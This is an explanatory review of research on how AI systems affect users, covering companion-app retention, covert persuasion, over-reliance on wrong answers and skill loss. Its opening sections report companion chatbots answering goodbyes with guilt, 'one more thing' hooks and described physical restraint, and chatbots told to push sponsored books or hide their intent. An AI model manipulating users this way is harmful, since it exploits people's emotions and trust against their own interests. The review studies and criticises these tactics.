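Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so their makers benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. The study first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some groups of long conversations.

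They then tested six apps as the companies offered them. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. PolyBuzz used a manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used one. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31% of all 1,200 replies.

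The table shows the share of manipulative replies that used each of the six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several. The last two columns come from later experiments, which measured how long people stayed after saying goodbye and how strongly other people said they would consider giving up the app.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
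|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
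| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral farewell, for comparison | | | 16 seconds | 46 |

The most common tactic is also the mildest, so the headline figure, like the one for user retention in DarkBench, may include some replies that show only ordinary warmth. It is also unclear who is responsible for the replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai and similar apps, so a character may act like a possessive boyfriend because a user wrote it that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither.

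### Why people stayed

To test the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. All five messages kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was the promise of "one more thing", after which people sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The paper describes the increase as up to fourteenfold, a ratio that is large mainly because the starting figure is so close to zero. In absolute terms, people stayed about 80 seconds longer.

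Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In questionnaires afterwards, people who had received the "one more thing" message reported more curiosity, which accounted for part of their extra time. For all five tactics, anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending a sharp reply and leaving. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. After Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again after eight that evening.

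A further experiment with 1,160 people tested the "one more thing" message after 5 and 15 minutes of chat. The message worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the chatbot. People rated their enjoyment the same with and without the message.

Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. Most people would wait to hear what follows "one more thing", because it leaves the conversation unfinished in a way that a neutral goodbye does not. A harmless question ("Shall I save that recipe before you go?") might have kept people too, but no group received one. The participants also hadn't planned to leave at that moment. They said goodbye because the experiment required it, during a paid session.

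### What the tactics cost the company

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how they would respond. They reacted most negatively to clinging and coercive replies. After the message about grabbing the user's arm, the average intention to quit was 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply, and the intention to criticise the app to others was 67, compared with 35. People also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit, though that rating was still low, at 37.

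The "one more thing" message did not significantly raise any of these ratings, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Market pressure might therefore lead companies to drop the crudest tactics and keep the one that holds users longest. But people were reacting to a single imagined exchange, and a user who hears "one more thing" every night might soon tire of it.

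Of the studies described here, the app audit provides the most evidence about products as people actually use them. It found that several popular companion apps tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, even after only a few messages, and that at least one competitor did not. The experiments show that one such reply can delay someone by about a minute. They do not show whether these delays become a habit, or whether they harm people who are lonely or very young.

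### When users choose the topic

In nearly all these experiments, the persuasive conversation is guaranteed to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and had people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then assigned 3,160 users to different versions for eight weeks. One version was instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

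The hidden persuasion had a tiny effect on attitudes, 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, some users of an unmodified assistant had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion built up over time.

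Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely the subject came up. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the users in the stealth group never encountered it. Rarity can't fully explain the small effect, though. If the instructions affected only the 60% who encountered the subject, the average effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to be weak as well as rare. Experiments that assign people a political topic, as DeepMind's did, therefore probably overstate how much an ordinary assistant would change its users' political views.

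Shopping is different because the customer brings up the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22% chose one. The share was about the same, 27%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the share rose to 61%, and fewer than one in four people noticed any bias. When they told it to hide its intent, the share was still 41%.

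It is less clear whether these readers were worse off. Readers could swap their book for $1, and roughly a third kept it, whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. A disappointing e-book costs little, but a chatbot could use the same methods to sell a loan or an insurance policy.

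## Accepting wrong answers from an AI

A chatbot with no hidden sales target can still lead people astray by being wrong. How much damage its errors do depends on how often people accept them. Two rates describe how people handle advice:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

A single accuracy score doesn't show over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. Ana accepts every answer and scores 80. Ben rejects 10 of the correct answers and gets those questions wrong, but he corrects 10 of the 20 errors, so he also scores 80. Ana's over-reliance rate is 100% and her under-reliance rate is 0%, while Ben's are 50% and 12.5%. On 100 harder questions, where the AI is right only half the time, Ana would score 50 and Ben would score about 69 if his rates stayed the same.

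Even these rates don't account for what people would have answered alone. In a stricter method, people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a 2012 review's measure of this kind, which counts the cases where a person switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources of an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of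 48 cases (35%). Overall, physicians corrected 110 answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

When physicians thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. They also adopted correct advice more often when they thought a source supported it (77%, compared with 34%). The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random. A wrong answer that was already plausible could have led physicians both to rate the sources favourably and to change their minds.

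### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The experiments behind the term "cognitive surrender" used an AI that was wrong much more often. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. In total, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials, each a single attempt at one puzzle.

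The seven puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation that sounded confident even when the answer was wrong.

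In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the assistant. Those who had it opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a rise of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a fall of 14 points (the paper's abstract gives 15).

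The 80% acceptance rate overstates the harm. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give without help, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some who accepted a wrong answer would have reached it anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better estimate of the harm, although the average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

The assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% with it and 65% without it, although their overall accuracy was only about 5 points higher with it. People who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. Still, the answers they were more confident in were somewhat more likely to be correct.

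### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those with unlimited time.

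In Shaw and Nave's experiments, hurried people who received correct answers from an AI scored far above hurried people working alone. Shaw and Nave say that accurate AI "buffered" the effect of time pressure, but when they pooled all three experiments, the time limit lowered scores by the same 13.5 points with accurate AI as without AI. People in a hurry also accepted wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% and 75%), but hurried people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider evidence on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous.

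In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the comparison group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones (92%, compared with 88%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, though they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

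### Who resisted

People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who did better on a two-minute reasoning test, were more likely to reject the assistant's error and solve the puzzle themselves. In the first experiment, once people had opened the chat, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer.

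These are correlations, and some are easy to explain. Good reasoners can often solve the puzzle without help, which makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so noticing three mistakes by the assistant might have lowered the trust they reported. The experiments therefore don't show that lowering people's trust would protect them, and it could lead them to reject correct answers more often.

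### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave present their results as support for their Tri-System Theory. It builds on the common division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They add a System 3 for reasoning outside the brain, in an AI. They argue that System 2 stays active in cognitive offloading but plays almost no part in cognitive surrender.

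The experiments don't measure that difference directly. When someone opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, the researchers counted following its answer as surrender (73% of such trials) and rejecting it and then solving the puzzle as offloading (20%). In the other 7%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This method counts people as having surrendered even if they studied the explanation carefully and found it convincing, and it leaves out anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the puzzle. "Offloading" is also an odd name for rejecting the AI's answer and working out the right one.

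People often take advice from a source that seems competent, and they do worse when the advice is bad. This simpler account would predict much the same results. No group in these experiments got the same answers from a person or a printed answer key, so the results do not show that AI advice works differently from other advice. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should have weakened deference if people were only judging the assistant's accuracy. But feedback did weaken it considerably, and seven puzzles gave people little time to learn.

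The description of System 3 as "emotion-neutral" is also hard to reconcile with companion apps that send pleading messages to users who try to leave. The theory provides terms for the ways people combine their own thinking with a machine's, but the data would be just as interesting without it.

### When access helps on average

The same data can show how accurate an AI must be before access to it does more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the AI is right. Using the abstract's rounded figures, access adds 25 points when the AI is right and costs 15 when it is wrong, so the two effects balance when:

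25*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

40*p* = 15

*p* = 0.375

On these puzzles, access to the AI therefore helps on average when the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. The assistant was right about half the time, which implies a small average gain of 5 points from having access, even though the experiment was designed to expose the effect of wrong answers.

The break-even point depends on how well people do alone, as the other results allow one to calculate. (The second experiment is missing because the paper does not report comparable figures for it.)

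| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 71% | 32% | 36% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Third, money and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 53% |

People's unaided performance was much better with money and feedback, so correct advice could help them less and wrong advice could do more harm. The AI then had to be right more than half the time to help overall. The third experiment measured performance without AI on only one puzzle per person, so its break-even points are rough. They still suggest that an AI accurate enough to help a beginner could make an expert perform worse.

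The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, although a wrong dose of a medicine could kill someone and a wrong answer to a puzzle does no harm. If a point lost to wrong advice mattered ten times as much as a point gained from correct advice, the break-even point would rise from 37.5% to about 86%.

The 15-point loss came from an assistant that was wrong half the time, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. If an AI is wrong once in 200 answers, people may stop checking, and each error could do more damage. People would still do much better on average with the AI, but a rare error, such as a wrong dose, could still harm someone.

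Errors can also be harder to spot than they were in this study. People can check the bat-and-ball answer by adding two prices, but few can check whether two medicines interact. The calculation also leaves out how well people do once they no longer have the AI.

### Physicians with flawed advice

Experts should be better placed to catch errors in their own field. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants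 consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 85%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These scores include the three cases without planted errors, so the difference on the flawed cases was probably larger.

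In the trial, even trained physicians who were free to ignore the AI's advice did worse when it was wrong than when it was right. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, or establish a break-even point. The researchers planted errors in half of the cases, so the trial also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors.

Explaining an AI's advice may not stop people from accepting it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews earlier medical trials, including one in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Warnings about specific recommendations may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI used ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained errors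 in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9).

### The case for deferring

If an AI is much more accurate than its user, accepting its answers without much scrutiny may be the sensible thing to do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

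(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.89

A user who knew only these figures should side with the AI in every disagreement. Doing so would produce an over-reliance rate of 100%, and following hunches to lower that rate would make the user's answers worse. Shaw and Nave accept a version of this argument, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy where a system is statistically superior.

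Medical trials provide some support for this. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In two later trials, AI helped physicians, but physicians using it still did not reliably outperform AI alone. This suggests that human review did not add a great deal to the AI's judgement. Written test cases may favour the AI, though, since a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and ask further questions.

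The argument gets stronger as models improve, but it depends on knowing how accurate the AI is on the question at hand. A model with a good overall record can still do badly in some subjects. A good human adviser helps by admitting when they don't know, and current models differ greatly in how often they do this.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it gets wrong by guessing instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the newer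 GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, even though only one other model answered more of the questions correctly.

These rates are wrong guesses as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, guessed wrong on about 5% and declined about 37%, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. If a model knew just as much but had a rate of 50%, it would guess wrong on 21% of the questions, and only about 73% of its answers would be right. The test is also harder than everyday use. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated it in October, it removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models.

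A model that often guesses may still be right more often than its user, so deferring to it can be reasonable. But the user can't assume that a direct answer isn't a guess. Deference is therefore easiest to defend on the kinds of question where someone has measured the model's accuracy and found it better than the user's. An obscure fact is still worth checking elsewhere when a lot depends on it.

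## What happens to skill and persistence when the AI is taken away

To find out what people learn when they practise with AI, researchers randomly assign them to practise a task with or without it, then test everyone without it. The AI group usually scores higher during practice, but partly because the AI is helping, so the unaided test is a better measure of learning.

Someone can score lower than others on that test because they learned less, without having lost any ability. Suppose two pupils can each solve 50 of 100 problems. After a month of practice, one solves 60 and the other, who used AI, solves 55.

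### Why practice with AI might teach less

The simplest explanation is missed practice. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem has not practiced adding fractions. A related idea, productive struggle, is that people learn most from problems that are hard but within reach, because failed attempts show them what they have misunderstood. An AI that supplies the answer straight away removes those attempts.

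*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two further, motivational explanations. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take. After a dozen answers that arrived within seconds, two minutes with pencil and paper can feel slow. People who always have help may also never find out what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

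### Fractions and reading questions

In the study reported by the South China Morning Post, Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants took the test immediately after practicing.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 was already given each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test.

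| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / comparison | Skipped: AI group / comparison | Effect on solving (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. In the comparison group, this removed people who could not do fractions. In the AI group, such people could get the answers from GPT-5 and stay in. The researchers ended up excluding 43 of 163 people (26%) from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 (3%) from the AI group. If everyone they excluded would have scored zero on the test, the averages for all the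 people originally assigned would have been:

comparison group: 0.74 × 120 / 163 = 0.54

AI group: 0.57 × 185 / 191 = 0.55

This is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the selection problem could account for the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment to fix it. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those, not the practice problems, to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that people had already seen, then removed it before the test, so both groups experienced the same change on the screen.

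The gap shrank to 6 points, or about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. It was about the same size among people who had solved all three easy problems (78%, compared with 85%). The third experiment had only one screening question, but its gap also remained after the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group.

The evidence on persistence is weaker. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance, and the first experiment has the selection problem. The remaining evidence comes from the third experiment, which was the smallest. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation "independent of ability", but people who have learned less also have more reason to skip.

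Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but skipping does not explain the whole difference in scores. In the second experiment, the AI group solved 79% of the problems they attempted and the comparison group solved 83%. In the third, the AI group solved 83% and the comparison group 90%.

Missed practice could explain much of this. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems had appeared in the practice set. The comparison group had attempted it alone and seen the solution if they got it wrong, while many people in the AI group may only have copied the answer. Nobody was retested later, so the effect may have lasted only a few hours.

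### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something they might need at work. The study recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a package of ready-made code for handling several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request.

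Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67% (*d* = 0.74). The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Engineers without AI made more errors during the task, including errors involving the concepts that the quiz covered. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, suggests that resolving these errors taught the engineers to debug. Programmers also need this skill to catch an AI's mistakes, so those who learn with an assistant may be less able to check its work.

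The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for novices who never become good at something, and "deskilling" for experts who get worse because they stop practising. Shen and Tamkin's result may be an early sign of never-skilling. But the quiz came only minutes after the task, and someone who did badly on it might still learn Trio over the next month. The researchers had also encouraged people to work as fast as possible, as many employers do, and this makes copying code more attractive than understanding it.

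### Answers and hints

After the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, 27% said they had asked it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group.

These results don't establish that asking for hints protects people, because the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. By the same reasoning, those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, but easy problems are poor at separating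 competent people from very good ones. Liu and colleagues also say that the contrast is not necessarily causal.

The same caution applies to the engineers. Twelve of them relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and they averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it for explanations or about concepts, and each of their subgroups averaged 65% or more. Those who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result had the highest average, 86%, but there were only two of them.

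*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people requested AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who requested it did worse once it was taken away. This may partly be because people who find the puzzles difficult are more likely to ask for help.

To test whether ready-made answers are to blame, researchers have to decide by chance who can get them. Two trials did this.

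In the first study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise mathematics with their usual materials, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the solution. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint version scored 127% higher. In the exam, which was taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put this loss at 0.19 standard deviations.

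The pupils who had received hints did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the loss, but the large improvement during practice did not carry over to the exam. The hints may not explain all of the difference between the chatbots, because the hint version also had the correct solutions in its instructions and so made fewer mistakes.

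Bastani then ran a longer trial in chess clubs with Stefanos Poulidis and Osbert Bastani, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. More than 200 students trained for 12 weeks on the same app, alongside their normal coaching. At important moments, the app told every student that a best move existed, without revealing it, and gave feedback after they moved. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button that showed them the best move whenever they wanted.

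Students with the button improved by 30%, and students without it by 64%. The difference persisted in tests weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. This is some of the best evidence that the effect can last beyond a single session.

The students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they were pressing it every three or four moves. A 15-minute experiment could not have detected this gradual increase. Strong players overused the button too. In interviews, students said they knew relying on it would hurt their learning, and one pointed out that it would not win games against humans.

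Poulidis reports that the loss was concentrated in positions that were difficult but achievable for the student, which supports the idea of productive struggle. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the loss may be due to less practice. Because both groups received AI tips, the trial can't show whether either group learned less than it would have without AI.

### Trials in which AI access helped

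Contractor and Reyes found a more encouraging result among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and writing an essay on it. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest had only search engines, websites and a set text. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards and another about a week later, and better scores earned more tickets in a prize draw.

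On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the comparison group, which averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences amount to 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question on the five-question first test and half a question on the ten-question second test. These effects are still large for education research. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

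The students wrote a second essay a week later, without AI. Those who had used AI in the first session wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, although the improvement in their overall marks could be due to chance.

AI access did not change how long students worked, but they spent less of that time drafting and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task more. The weakest quarter of students, by either college grades or SAT scores, gained almost nothing. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which could account for up to a third of their immediate gain.

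Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs to see how students had used ChatGPT. About half of the users asked it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. The students who had it do the work wrote much better essays in the first session (by 0.54 standard deviations), but their essays were no better a week later. Their test scores a week later were 0.19 standard deviations above the comparison group's, which could be chance, while the scores of students who asked for explanations were 0.29 above. The groups were too small for the difference between 0.19 and 0.29 to show that one approach taught more, and here too the students had chosen their approach.

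Two other trials that Contractor and Reyes cite also found lasting benefits, each of 0.41 standard deviations. One tested cover-letter writing after 24 hours, and the other tested people's ability to modify code after a week.

André Barcaui gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after an assignment about AI. Students who had been free to use ChatGPT for the assignment averaged 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for those who had studied without it, ScienceAlert reports.

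### Reviews of the research

Research on AI in schools is growing quickly but still limited. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by Stanford University's SCALE research group, identified 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that these came from a pool of 1,686. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently.

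Five of the newly added studies of students took place in US schools, whereas the March edition included none. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted at the time in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that much of the research involved adults, other countries or a single short session.

Contractor and Reyes pooled their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Individual results ranged from clear losses to clear gains, so the average is weak evidence about any particular tool.

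Some other pooled estimates are much less trustworthy. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of studies that combine earlier results on AI in education, all 39 of which reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, examined 14 of them and found serious errors. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically invited work on AI's benefits, which may discourage researchers from submitting disappointing results.

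### What separates the gains from the losses

The table compares each AI group's unaided results with those of its comparison group. In the chess trial, the comparison group also received AI tips.

| Trial | What the AI did during practice | Delay before the test | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Gave full answers on request | None | 0.20 SD lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote code on request | Minutes | 0.74 SD lower |
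| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Gave full answers on request | Short | 0.19 SD lower |
| School mathematics, safeguards | Gave hints | Short | About the same |
| Chess | Revealed the best move on request | Up to several weeks | Less than half the improvement |
| Barcaui | Helped with an assignment | 45 days | 1.1 points lower out of 10 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explained concepts, and sometimes drafted text | One week | 0.27 SD higher |

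Losses appeared both immediately and after weeks, so the delay doesn't explain the pattern. Unrestricted access doesn't either, because Barcaui's students and those at Middlebury could all use ChatGPT as they liked.

The kind of work the AI replaced explains more. In the fraction, coding and chess trials, the AI could do the same steps that people later had to do alone. At Middlebury, the tests covered facts and mechanisms that students had to understand and remember, and ChatGPT's explanations could help with that. Of the Middlebury students allowed to use AI, 57% had ChatGPT explain concepts and 31% had it draft text. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group mainly used it to get answers.

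How much students learn with AI also depends on how long they study. The Middlebury students worked for just as long with AI as without it, but they were in a supervised room with little else to do. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner. If a student learns 10% more per minute with AI but studies for half as long, she learns only 55% as much. Contractor and Reyes make this point themselves, and do not claim that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. They cite a study in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, with the losses concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it.

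The trials differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest explanations. The mathematics and chess trials are the strongest evidence that answers on demand reduce learning, because the researchers, not the learners, decided who could get them. These two trials do not show whether a student determined to learn could use the same chatbot without harm.

### Skills over months and years

Nearly all these trials involved people who were still learning. Evidence about longer periods, or about experts, is mostly observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who practised in a way the researchers link to AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this association did not appear among those who had belonged to teams for major contests. The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select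 people who use it to supplement their practice, because those who use it to replace practice fail to qualify.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the video. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In these, the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, was 22%, compared with 28% in the three months before the AI was introduced.

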